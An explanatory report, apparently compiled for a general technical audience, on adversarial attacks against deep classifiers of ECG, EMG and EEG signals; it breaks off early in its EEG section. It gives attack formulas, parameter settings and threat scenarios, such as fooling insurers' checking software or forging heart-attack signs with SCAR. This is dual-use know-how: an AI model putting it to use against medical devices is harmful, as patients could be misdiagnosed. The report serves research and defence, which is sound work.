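# Adversarial attacks on deep models for ECG, EMG and EEG signals, and the defences against them

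## What is an adversarial attack on a biosignal model?

An adversarial attack on a biosignal model is a deliberate change to a recording that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although a person looking at the trace would see nothing wrong. A biosignal is an electrical or optical recording of the body over time. This report covers three electrical biosignals, the electrocardiogram (ECG) from the heart, the electromyogram (EMG) from skeletal muscle and the electroencephalogram (EEG) from the brain. The attacker's change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed recording is called an adversarial example. Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers in 2013. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated it on a heart-rhythm classifier, and *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (Zhang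 and Wu, 2019) demonstrated it on three EEG decoders.

### The signals and the models that read them

Martinek, Ladrova and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*, define a bioelectrical signal as the sum of many cells' action potentials, which are brief changes in the voltage across a cell's membrane. The signal is weak at the skin. The voltages and frequency bands below come from *Wireless transmission of biosignals for hyperbaric chamber applications*.

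| Signal | Source | Voltage | Frequency band | Typical task for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | Heart | 0.5–4 mV | 0.01–250 Hz | Arrhythmia diagnosis |
| EMG | Skeletal muscle | 0.1–5 mV | 0–10,000 Hz | Gesture control |
| EEG | Brain | 5–300 µV | 0–150 Hz | Brain-computer interfaces, seizure detection |

Reference works give different values for these limits. The University of Rhode Island's *Biopotentials* gives a narrower EEG range of 25–100 µV and lists two ECG bands, 0.05–150 Hz for diagnosis and 0.5–40 Hz for monitoring. Amplitude also varies within a signal. In a heartbeat, the spike from the ventricles (the QRS complex) reaches about 1 mV, while the P wave from the atria reaches only 0.1–0.2 mV, according to Martinek and colleagues. A 10 µV change is therefore about 1% of the QRS complex's amplitude but 5–10% of the P wave's.

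Han and colleagues attacked a typical ECG model, a 13-layer convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the signal. The network classifies single-lead recordings of 9 to 60 seconds as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm, or noise. EMG networks recognize hand gestures from muscle activity, for instance to control a prosthesis or an exoskeleton. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) reports that their accuracy is above 98% on a standard dataset.

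EEG has the widest range of uses. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands for a device. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three common kinds: motor imagery, where the user imagines moving a hand or foot; the P300, a rise in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus; and the brain's steady response to a flickering light. The usual decoder is EEGNet, a convolutional network with only about 1,000 parameters. Other networks diagnose epilepsy, and *Perturbing BEAMs* shows that small perturbations can make them misdiagnose it.

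### From electrode to classifier

An electrode converts the body's ion current into electron current, which an amplifier enlarges. Analogue filters limit the signal's bandwidth before it is digitised. For surface EMG, *Analysis and Biophysics of Surface EMG for Physiotherapists and Kinesiologists* recommends a filter cut-off below half the sampling rate, and most analogue-to-digital converters have 12 or 16 bits.

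The converter turns voltage into whole numbers, and software turns those back into millivolts. *Superelastic Radiative Cooling Metafabric for Comfortable Epidermal Electrophysiological Monitoring* prints the conversion for a simple ECG sensor with 10 bits, a 3.3-volt supply and a gain of 1,100:

ECG (mV) = (count / 2¹⁰ − 1/2) × 3.3 × 1,000 / 1,100

One count is therefore worth about 2.9 µV. Two heartbeats that differ by much less than that will mostly produce the same numbers.

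Digital filters then remove interference. Martinek and colleagues list mains hum of up to 5 mV and breathing drift of up to 1 mV, both larger than any scalp EEG signal. An EMG pipeline in *Enhanced rehabilitation after total joint replacement using a wearable high-density surface electromyography* keeps 20–450 Hz and uses a notch filter to remove 50 Hz mains hum.

The last step is standardisation, which subtracts the signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) describe a full processing chain for motor imagery. They take 22 EEG channels at 250 samples per second, keep frequencies of 4–38 Hz, convert to microvolts, standardise with running averages and extract the segment from half a second before the cue to four seconds after it. The decoder receives about 24,750 numbers for each imagined movement.

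An attacker can interfere with this chain at several points. The earliest is before the electrode. In *Adversarial Stimuli*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022) altered what users of a motor-imagery BCI saw on the screen, and the decoder's performance fell across all participants. An attacker can also try to inject a signal by radio at the electrode or its leads. Zhang and Wu place a "jamming module" between preprocessing and the classifier, since many BCIs send preprocessed EEG to a computer, a phone or the cloud. Stored files are also a target. Han and colleagues mention falsified insurance claims and biased clinical trials, and Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, altered stolen EEG recordings to pass an identity check.

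An attacker has finer control when the perturbation enters later in the processing chain. Someone who can change the data just before it reaches the classifier can set every number the classifier receives. A perturbation that enters at the electrode must first pass through all the later processing, and a 4–38 Hz filter, for example, would remove most of a perturbation at 60 Hz. Most of the research assumes late entry, often without saying so. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes the same habit in work on adversarial examples in general.

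### The attacker's problem

Write x for the recording, y for its correct class, θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Training holds the recordings fixed and adjusts θ to make the loss small. The attack holds θ fixed and adjusts the recording to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as an optimisation problem over the perturbation δ:

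maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Without it, the attacker could trivially succeed by replacing the whole recording with someone else's.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ). Two are common:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

An L-infinity budget limits the change to each sample separately, so an attacker can alter every sample at once. An L2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in one sharp spike or spread thinly across the recording. The two norms diverge as recordings get longer. For example, a perturbation that moves each of 24,750 values by ε has an L-infinity norm of ε and an L2 norm of about 157ε.

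Neither norm measures what a clinician would notice. In a viewing test in *ECGadv* (2019), a smoothness measure matched people's judgements of how similar curves looked better than the L2 norm did, and Han and colleagues built smooth perturbations for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits fit real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. That argument assumes a real attacker can do at least as much as the norm-bounded one, which may not be true for biosignals if the attacker has to work through an electrode.

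### One step: FGSM

For a deep network nobody can solve the maximisation exactly, so attacks approximate it. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each sample of the recording, how fast the loss rises as that sample rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every sample by the full budget in that direction:

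x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In a simple example, a linear classifier receives a recording of four samples, in millivolts. It multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive score means "abnormal". The correct answer is "abnormal", and the perturbation budget is ε = 0.1 mV.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal x | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
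| Weight | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.40 | 0.80 | −1.20 | 0.40 |
| Perturbation | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Adversarial example | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The original score is 0.5 − 1.8 + 1.8 − 0.1 = 0.4, which the logistic function turns into a 60% probability of "abnormal". The logistic loss is 0.51, and its gradient is the list of weights multiplied by 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. After the step, the score is 0.4 − 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.2 = −0.3. The probability drops to 43%, the loss rises to 0.85 and the answer changes to "normal".

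Random noise of the same size would probably not have changed the answer, because only three of the sixteen ways to move each of the four samples up or down by 0.1 do so. FGSM directly computes the most damaging one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a linear classifier, this step is exactly the worst perturbation the L-infinity budget allows. It raised the error rate of their own linear model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

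The choice of norm changes the attack. The perturbation in the table has an L2 norm of 0.2. An attacker with that L2 budget would move each sample in proportion to its weight, the third by 0.155 and the first by 0.05, and push the score slightly lower, to −0.37.

FGSM needs the correct label y, but an attacker who intercepts live EEG does not know which movement the user is imagining. Zhang and Wu use the model's own prediction instead, which works well as long as the model is usually right.

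### Many steps: PGD

In a deep network the gradient changes as the recording moves, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

The projection Π brings the result back within the budget. For L-infinity, it clips any sample that differs from its original value by more than ε. PGD gives no improvement on the toy classifier because the signs of the gradient never change. With α = 0.04, it reaches the same adversarial example in three steps.

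PGD can stop at a local maximum, where no small change raises the loss but a higher loss is possible elsewhere. Attackers therefore usually restart it from random points inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues did this up to 100,000 times for single images and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. PGD has been the benchmark since then.

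Rehman and Shafique ran PGD on EEGNet, a small decoder, with 20 steps, a step size of α = ε/4 and five restarts. In their pilot, accuracy was the same after 10, 20 and 50 steps, which suggests that the attack had converged. PGD lowered accuracy only slightly more than the single-step FGSM attack, by 0.06 percentage points at the smallest perturbation budget and 0.93 at the largest.

### What the attacker wants and knows

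So far the attacker has wanted any wrong answer, which makes the attack untargeted. A targeted attack aims at a class t of the attacker's choosing. It lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the one-step version:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when a model has only two classes. With more classes, targeting is harder and often more dangerous. Han and colleagues aimed to have atrial fibrillation classified as "normal", since a missed diagnosis can lead to a stroke, and accepted any wrong label for the other classes. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* describes perturbations that make a BCI speller, a device for typing by EEG, output whatever character the attacker picks.

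Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has those parameters. This attacker may be an insider, someone with a leaked or published model, or the designer testing the worst case. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients but can, for example, buy the device, feed it inputs and record the outputs. One method is to train a substitute model on those outputs and attack it, hoping that the same adversarial example also works on the original model, which is called transfer. Zhang and Wu, like Wu and colleagues, reserve the term "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the training data but not the model.

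Defenders should plan for white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says to assume that the adversary knows how the system works. A model that is robust against a white-box attacker is also robust against a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

### Measuring success

Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under a stated attack and budget. On four-class motor imagery, Rehman and Shafique measured 57.39% for EEGNet on clean recordings and 22.83% under PGD at ε = 0.005, slightly worse than guessing. Attack success rate usually means the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. It was 74% for Han and colleagues' ECG network.

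Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank the same results differently. The ECG network started at about 88% accuracy, so a 74% success rate leaves it at roughly 23%, the same as EEGNet. But EEGNet started at a lower accuracy, so its drop corresponds to a success rate of about 60%, assuming the attack corrected none of its original errors.

Robust accuracy is also misleading unless it is reported with clean accuracy. When Rehman and Shafique deleted 70% of EEGNet's weights, its accuracy under attack rose to 24.01%. But its clean accuracy had fallen to 25.96%, so the network was guessing and the attack could do little to lower its accuracy further.

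### Why budgets in different units do not compare

A perturbation budget of 0.005 cannot be interpreted without its unit. Rehman and Shafique attack the signal after standardisation, so their budget is in standard deviations. Han and colleagues give ε = 10 for ECG without a unit.

If the pipeline standardises signals by dividing by a standard deviation σ, a change of δ microvolts becomes δ/σ, and a budget of ε standard deviations equals εσ microvolts. The same ε can therefore allow different changes in microvolts, because σ differs between signals, people and channels. The values of σ below are round numbers for illustration.

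| Recording | σ | 0.005 standard deviations equals | 1 µV equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet EEG channel | 10 µV | 0.05 µV | 0.1 standard deviations |
| Strong EEG channel | 50 µV | 0.25 µV | 0.02 standard deviations |
| ECG | 200 µV | 1 µV | 0.005 standard deviations |

A perturbation budget set in standard deviations therefore allows twenty times more voltage on this ECG than on the quiet EEG channel, while one set in microvolts allows a perturbation twenty times larger, relative to the signal, on the EEG. Neither unit is right for every purpose, because microvolts suit an attacker at the electrode and standard deviations describe what the network receives.

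Running averages complicate the conversion because σ then changes during the recording, so a constant budget in standardised units varies in microvolts. An attacker who perturbs the signal before standardisation also changes the mean and σ. The unit can differ even within one paper. Zhang and Wu subtract the mean from their P300 recordings and divide by 10, but they scale a second dataset by its standard deviation and a third by a moving average, so the same ε does not represent the same perturbation size across the three datasets.

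### Attacks that know the defence

A defence has to withstand an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Defences most often fail because of gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to attacks such as FGSM and PGD but leaves adversarial examples that an attacker can find by other means. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine recent image defences relied on this effect, and broke six of the seven completely. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more defences, even though their inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of masking, such as one-step attacks that outperform iterative ones, black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones, and attacks that fail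 even when the perturbation size is unlimited. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that these signs do not cover every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

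## How are ECG classifiers fooled?

The gradient attacks that fool image classifiers also fool ECG classifiers, but they leave visible marks on the trace. When the gradient has opposite signs at two neighbouring samples, PGD, one of these attacks, moves them apart, and after enough steps one sits at the top of the perturbation budget and the other at the bottom. The result looks like a small square wave on top of the heartbeat, a pattern no heart produces. Han and colleagues showed two clinicians 100 pairs of recordings, each with an original and its PGD version, and the clinicians picked out the altered one 95% of the time.

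A small change is much harder to see in an image than in a plotted ECG. *ECGadv* illustrates this with two lists of numbers between −1 and 1 that differ by 0.1 at a few points. The lists look nearly identical as greyscale images but visibly different as curves. Research on ECG attacks has therefore focused mostly on finding perturbations that look natural when plotted.

### Smoothing the perturbation inside the attack

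Han and colleagues include smoothing in the attack's optimisation, so that it searches only among smooth perturbations. They call the result a smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP). An attacker could instead run PGD and smooth the result afterwards, but this may remove part of what fools the network.

The attacker keeps a raw perturbation u, with one number per sample, and never adds it to the recording directly. The network receives

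x_adv(u) = x + (1/5) · Σᵢ u ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ), for i = 1, …, 5

Here K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel of s weights that add up to one. The weight at distance k from the centre is proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²). The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, which replaces each sample with the weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The five kernels are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples wide, with σ = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. At the dataset's 300 samples per second, they span roughly 17 to 63 milliseconds.

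The attack then goes as follows:

1. Run ordinary PGD for 20 steps, with a budget of ε = 10 and a step size of α = 1, and take the resulting perturbation as the first u.
2. Smooth u with each of the five kernels, average the five results and add them to the recording.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to u.
4. Move every entry of u by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip it to between −ε and ε.
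5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 forty times.

Since each kernel's weights add up to one, the smoothed perturbation cannot exceed ε either. The kernels are symmetric, so the gradient for u is the ordinary gradient smoothed by the same kernels, except at the ends of the recording. Each entry of u therefore moves in the direction that helps the attack over a neighbourhood of samples.

Suppose u jumps from −10 to +10 between two neighbouring samples. The narrowest kernel alone turns the jump into the sequence −10, −8.9, −4.0, 4.0, 8.9, 10. Averaging all five kernels smooths it further, reducing the largest change between neighbouring samples from 20 to about 3.3 and spreading the transition over about 60 milliseconds.

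The budget of 10 has no unit in the paper, but Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, cite it as 10 µV.

### The test on PhysioNet recordings

The recordings came from a public competition, the 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, which supplied 8,528 single-lead ECGs: 5,076 with normal rhythm, 758 with atrial fibrillation, 2,415 with another rhythm and 279 that were mostly noise. Han and colleagues trained their 13-layer network on 90% of them and attacked it on the other 850 or so. On unaltered recordings, the network's accuracy was 88%. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.87 over the three heart-rhythm classes.

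The attack overturned 74% of the network's correct diagnoses. That figure combines targeted attacks on atrial fibrillation with untargeted attacks on the other classes. If the split kept the classes in proportion, only about 76 test recordings showed atrial fibrillation. Han and colleagues do not report a separate success rate for these recordings, so it is unknown how often the attack made the network miss atrial fibrillation.

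Two clinicians, a medicine specialist and a cardiac electrophysiologist, then compared 250 adversarial examples with their originals. On average, they judged that 246.5 of the 250 pairs (98.6%) belonged to the same class, although the perturbation had changed the network's diagnosis.

The same two clinicians also tried to tell smooth adversarial examples from the originals, again in 100 pairs. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 95% for PGD examples and the 50% expected from guessing. The electrophysiologist scored 65% and the other specialist 59%. The paper calls the smooth examples indistinguishable from real ECGs, which is a slight overstatement because 62% is probably better than chance. But the test was easier than clinical practice, where nobody has the unaltered recording to compare.

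### Adversarial examples are not isolated points

An ECG can have many adversarial examples close together, so measurement noise won't necessarily restore the right answer. Han and colleagues tested this on one ECG in three ways. First, they added random noise to its adversarial example, smoothed the perturbation and clipped it to the maximum allowed size. They made 1,000 versions this way, and the network misclassified them all. Next, they took pairs of these versions that crossed each other and joined the left part of one to the right part of the other. The network misclassified all of these too. Finally, they treated the 1,000 versions as a band around the original trace, drew a random value from the band at each time step and smoothed the result. They made another 1,000 recordings this way, and all of them fooled the network.

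For most recordings, the attacker does not need an exact waveform. Adding noise still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the test recordings on which the attack had originally fooled the classifier. The noise had a standard deviation of 5, half the budget, but averaging by the five kernels reduced this to about 1.5. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial examples fill a region around the one PGD finds, but not that the region is large.

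### ECGadv: altering a file or a live signal

*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2020) distinguishes two settings. In a Type I attack, the attacker can edit the digital recording. The attacker could be a cardiologist deceiving an insurer's checking software, or a hacker intercepting data on its way to a cloud service. In a Type II attack, the attacker injects a signal while the device is recording. Both attacks are white-box and targeted.

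Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the loss, *ECGadv* looks for the least noticeable perturbation that reaches the target class t:

minimise D(x, x_adv) + c · f(x_adv), where f = max(0, largest other score − score of t)

D measures how different the two recordings look. The term f is zero once the network gives the target class its highest score, and the constant c sets the weight of f relative to D.

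For D, Chen and colleagues propose a smoothness measure. With δ as the perturbation,

d_smooth(δ) = variance of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

A perturbation scores zero on the smoothness measure if it raises the whole trace by a constant or tilts it in a straight line, and scores high if it jumps up and down. The measure doesn't limit the perturbation's size, so Chen and colleagues also tried adding a small multiple of the squared L2 norm.

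Chen and colleagues attacked an open-source 34-layer network for the same PhysioNet recordings. They took up to 360 correctly classified recordings per class and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the three other classes. With the L2 norm, success ranged from 95% (other rhythm to "normal") to 100%. With smoothness it was at least 99.7% for every pair of classes, and with the mixture it was 100%. These rates are higher than the 74% of Han and colleagues even though the attacks were targeted, but *ECGadv* could make the perturbation as large as needed, while SAP had to stay within ε = 10.

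The Type II attack is harder because the attacker does not know when the recording will start, and the device will filter the signal it receives. *ECGadv* handles the unknown timing by optimising the perturbation over many random shifts at once. To account for the filters, it removes frequencies below 0.05 Hz and at 50 or 60 Hz from the perturbation during the optimisation. Chen and colleagues made each perturbation from a single recording and added it to 100 others of the same class, at 200 random shifts. Average success rates ranged from 97.5% to 100% across pairs of classes.

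Such a perturbation is nearly universal, since it works on recordings the attacker has never seen, as long as they belong to the right class. It has to be fairly large, so the optimisation sets a minimum size. The perturbations in this test lasted the full 30 seconds. When Chen and colleagues shortened them in steps down to five seconds, the success rate dropped sharply for most pairs of classes. It dropped least when the target was "other rhythm", probably because that class covers so many different waveforms.

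All of this was simulated because Chen and colleagues lacked the equipment for a physical test. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues later carried out a hardware attack in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021). Han and colleagues acknowledged that a hacker would have difficulty repeating their attack in the real world, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

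### Which distance matches what a reader sees?

Each attack needs some measure of how visible a perturbation is, and the measures disagree. Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, a thesis at Emory University, proposed the Wasserstein distance. People often explain it as the work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. For a perturbation of a single-lead recording, it comes down to a sum of running totals:

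W(δ) = |δ₁| + |δ₁ + δ₂| + … + |δ₁ + … + δₙ|

Two four-sample perturbations illustrate the disagreement:

| Perturbation (mV) | L-infinity | L2 | Smoothness measure | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.2 |

The two norms give the same value for a steady shift and a zigzag of the same amplitude. The smoothness measure rates the shift as the smaller change, while the Wasserstein distance rates the zigzag as smaller because its ups and downs cancel in the running total. Since these two measures disagree, at most one of them can be a good general guide to what people notice.

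The evidence for smoothness is better. In *ECGadv*, 57 crowd workers saw an original ECG with two adversarial versions and chose the version that looked closer to the original. The smoothness version won 81% of 600 comparisons against the L2 version. It also beat the mixture of smoothness and L2, but only by 60% to 40%. In the study by Han and colleagues, smoothing also reduced the clinicians' detection rate from 95% to 62%.

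For his thesis, Wessell asked six medical professionals at Emory University Hospital to label single heartbeats as natural or computer-generated. They saw 206 adversarial beats and 13 real ones, without the originals for comparison. Wessell had made the adversarial beats with seven distances and selected most of them at attack success rates of 90–95%.

| Source of the beat | Share judged natural |
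|---|---|
| L2 | 40.0% |
| L-infinity | 43.1% |
| Mixtures of L2 and Wasserstein | 42.2–45.0% |
| Wasserstein | 45.8% |
| Real recordings | 51.3% |

The Wasserstein distance did better than the L2 norm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detecting a true difference of six percentage points would take roughly 1,100 judgements per distance, and Wessell had 168 to 180. The judgements are also weak evidence of which distance produces better fakes, because the readers accepted real beats as natural only about half the time. One reader told Wessell afterwards that physicians have very little experience with single-beat recordings.

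A perturbation that clinicians can see may still not change their diagnosis. In the *ECGadv* study, three cardiologists classified 12 originals and 36 adversarial examples in random order. Each gave every adversarial example the same class as its original, even the L2 versions with their small, odd peaks. The cardiologists thought the perturbations might be instrument noise. They also judged rhythm mostly by the intervals between the large peaks, and the perturbations mostly fell between those peaks. None of these distances measures whether a perturbation changes a clinician's diagnosis.

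### SCAR: a perturbation that looks like disease

Smooth perturbations were still a standard threat model in late 2025. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) generates "on-manifold" perturbations, which keep the signal within the range of realistic ECGs, and uses them to train a model for children with congenital heart disease. *CPR* (2025) describes SAP as a severe threat.

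Liao, who was also corresponding author on *CPR*, argued for visible attacks in the same month. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao call the usual imperceptible perturbation budgets "clinically irrelevant" for universal attacks, because heartbeats differ so much between people that no single 10 µV perturbation fools a model on most of them. They add that a cardiologist who sees high-frequency jitter will dismiss it as an artefact. Their attack therefore makes a visible change that resembles a disease.

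*SCAR* attacks 12-lead ECGs, the standard hospital recording, in which electrodes on the limbs and chest give twelve views of the heart. It looks for one perturbation v to add to every recording, under three constraints:

- **Amplitude:** at most 0.1 mV in the limb leads and chest lead V1, and 0.2 mV in chest leads V2 to V6. The larger limit is 20 times the usual 10 µV and as high as a large P wave.
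- **Frequency:** nothing above 15 Hz.
- **Smoothness:** averaging over a window of 25 samples, or 50 milliseconds.

At each step, the attack computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to v, removes its frequencies above 15 Hz and smooths it with a Gaussian kernel. The smoothed gradient g′ gives the update

vₖ₊₁ = Π(vₖ + α · g′ / ‖g′‖₂)

where Π clips each lead to its amplitude limit. SAP also uses a smoothed gradient, as the symmetry of its kernels implies, but it starts again for every recording. *SCAR* accumulates its updates over the whole dataset. It also drops the sign function, so it does not turn a smooth gradient back into a square wave.

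Jia and Liao used PTB-XL, a public dataset of 12-lead ECGs, to make the perturbation against a convolutional network. Their baseline was the universal form of DeepFool, an older method for finding small perturbations. They gave it the same amplitude limits but applied the filtering and smoothing only at the end.

| Data | Network | Filtered DeepFool | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | Convolutional (source model) | 80.3% | 82.5% |
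| PTB-XL | ResNet | 16.6% | 58.1% |
| PTB-XL | Convolutional transformer | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| CPSC2018 | Convolutional | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | Convolutional | 31.1% | 35.4% |

The case for smoothing inside the optimisation depends on the ResNet row. On the other models, the two methods are within about four percentage points of each other, and the baseline did better on the transformer. Smoothing at the end barely weakened the attack on the source model.

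The attack was untargeted, but 90.2% of its successes were misclassified as myocardial infarction (a heart attack), while the baseline's errors were spread over several classes. Jia and Liao explain that the perturbation raises the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the following T wave, and that this is the easiest way to cause a misclassification under their constraints. The perturbation's amplitude is large enough for this to matter, since cardiologists commonly treat ST elevation of about 0.1 mV in two neighbouring leads, or 0.2 mV in leads V2 and V3, as a sign of infarction.

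It is less clear how one fixed perturbation can do this to everyone. Heart rates differ and recordings start at different points in the heartbeat, so the same bump will fall on the ST segment in one recording and on the P wave in another. The published method does not align the perturbation with the beats. The paper shows a convincing ST elevation in one example, but we can't tell from that how often it happens.

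### Does a forged heart attack count as an adversarial example?

Under Han and colleagues' definition, an adversarial example keeps the label of the original, so the model is wrong because a competent reader would still give the original answer. If *SCAR* really makes a healthy ECG show an infarction, a cardiologist would also read it as an infarction. The model would then have classified the trace correctly, even though the patient has no infarction.

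Whether this forgery counts depends on what "correct" means. If the correct class is the patient's true condition, the forgery qualifies because it causes a misdiagnosis. If the correct class is what the trace shows, it doesn't qualify, because the attack has changed the correct class and the model has classified the new trace correctly. The second definition is more useful for judging a model, because no classifier that sees only the trace could tell a perfect forgery from a real infarction, and one that ignored the forgery would also miss real infarctions. Protecting against such forgeries would require other information, such as the patient's earlier ECGs or proof that nobody altered the file.

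In the extreme case, an attacker replaces the patient's ECG with another person's, which requires no gradients. *ECGadv* separates this substitution attack from adversarial ones because an ECG is nearly as individual as a fingerprint, so a system could detect the swap by comparing the ECG with the patient's earlier recordings. A *SCAR* recording falls between the two kinds of attack because it keeps most of the patient's own waveform.

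It is also uncertain whether *SCAR* changes the apparent diagnosis in most recordings. If it did, other good infarction detectors should detect the infarction too. But the transformer's classification changed for only 31% of recordings from the same dataset, and Jia and Liao also report 90.2% robustness to *SCAR* for a model they had trained on PGD examples. It seems more likely that the perturbation mostly exploits quirks of the first network, as an ordinary adversarial example does, than that these other models miss obvious infarctions.

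If cardiologists diagnosed the altered recordings without knowing about the attack, their answers could show how many are forgeries and how many are ordinary adversarial examples. Jia and Liao write that cardiologists found perturbations below 0.2 mV consistent with plausible disease, but do not report how many cardiologists took part or how often they were fooled.

Their practical argument holds where a cardiologist reads every ECG. There, an imperceptible attack makes the model disagree with a person who still sees the correct diagnosis and will usually prevail, whereas a forgery could mislead both. But many ECGs never reach a cardiologist. Han and colleagues were concerned with altered insurance claims and with consumer devices that may produce millions of recordings a week, too many for clinicians to read. *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*,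 the journal version of their study, advises particular care where someone has an incentive to cause a misclassification. An invisible perturbation is enough in those settings. The objection about jitter applies to plain PGD but much less to SAP, which clinicians spotted only 62% of the time.

### ECG foundation models

The models have changed since these attacks began. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) describes a move towards foundation encoders, which are networks pre-trained on large collections of ECGs and then reused for many tasks. ECGFounder was trained on 10.77 million ECGs from 1.82 million patients and HuBERT-ECG on 9.1 million ECGs, each over a thousand times the number in the PhysioNet challenge. A developer can leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its features.

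Reusing an encoder could make an attack more valuable, since a perturbation that distorts the encoder's features might affect every classifier built on them. Some encoders also have public weights, which gives an attacker white-box access to most of the system. As of December 2026, however, there appears to be no published adversarial-example attack on an ECG foundation model. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* compares eight of these models on 26 clinical tasks and examines how well they perform with different amounts of training data, but this provides little evidence of how they behave under attack.

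The published attacks target privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) describes attacks that try to find out whether a particular person's ECGs were in the training data. In *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the original ECG from the features that a cloud service returns. Neither paper's attacks make a model give a wrong diagnosis.

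*PhysioTRACE* (2026) gives some indirect evidence of how ECG classifiers might be fooled. It stress-tested ECGFounder and a smaller encoder, CLEF-Small, without an attacker, on 8,888 ECGs from two types of recording device. In these data, the device type was strongly associated with the label the classifier had to predict. When the test reversed that association, a classifier built on CLEF-Small lost 0.113 in AUROC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, while a control classifier lost 0.053. The difference between these losses was about 2.6 times as large as for ECGFounder. The classifiers relied on traces of the device despite pre-training on large collections. An attacker might be able to imitate such traces, but *PhysioTRACE* did not test this.

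The closest direct evidence comes from EEG. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, attacked private classifiers built on public EEG encoders. The attacker had the encoder and a small set of labelled recordings but could not query the private model, and the adversarial examples still transferred. For ECG, CLEF-Small's weights and labelled datasets such as PTB-XL are also public, so a similar attack looks feasible, though its success rate is unknown.

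## How are EEG decoders fooled?

A natural-looking waveform matters less for EEG attacks than for ECG attacks, because a brain-computer interface runs in real time and usually nobody reads the trace. The attacker's main problem is timing, because the decoder receives a short recording, or trial, every few seconds, and the attacker has to change it before the decoder answers. Zhang and Wu set this problem aside in 2019 and first asked whether gradient attacks work on EEG at all. Several later methods try to solve the timing problem.

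### Attacking without the true label

Zhang and Wu call their attack unsupervised FGSM, because it uses the model's own answer y′ in place of the true label:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y′))

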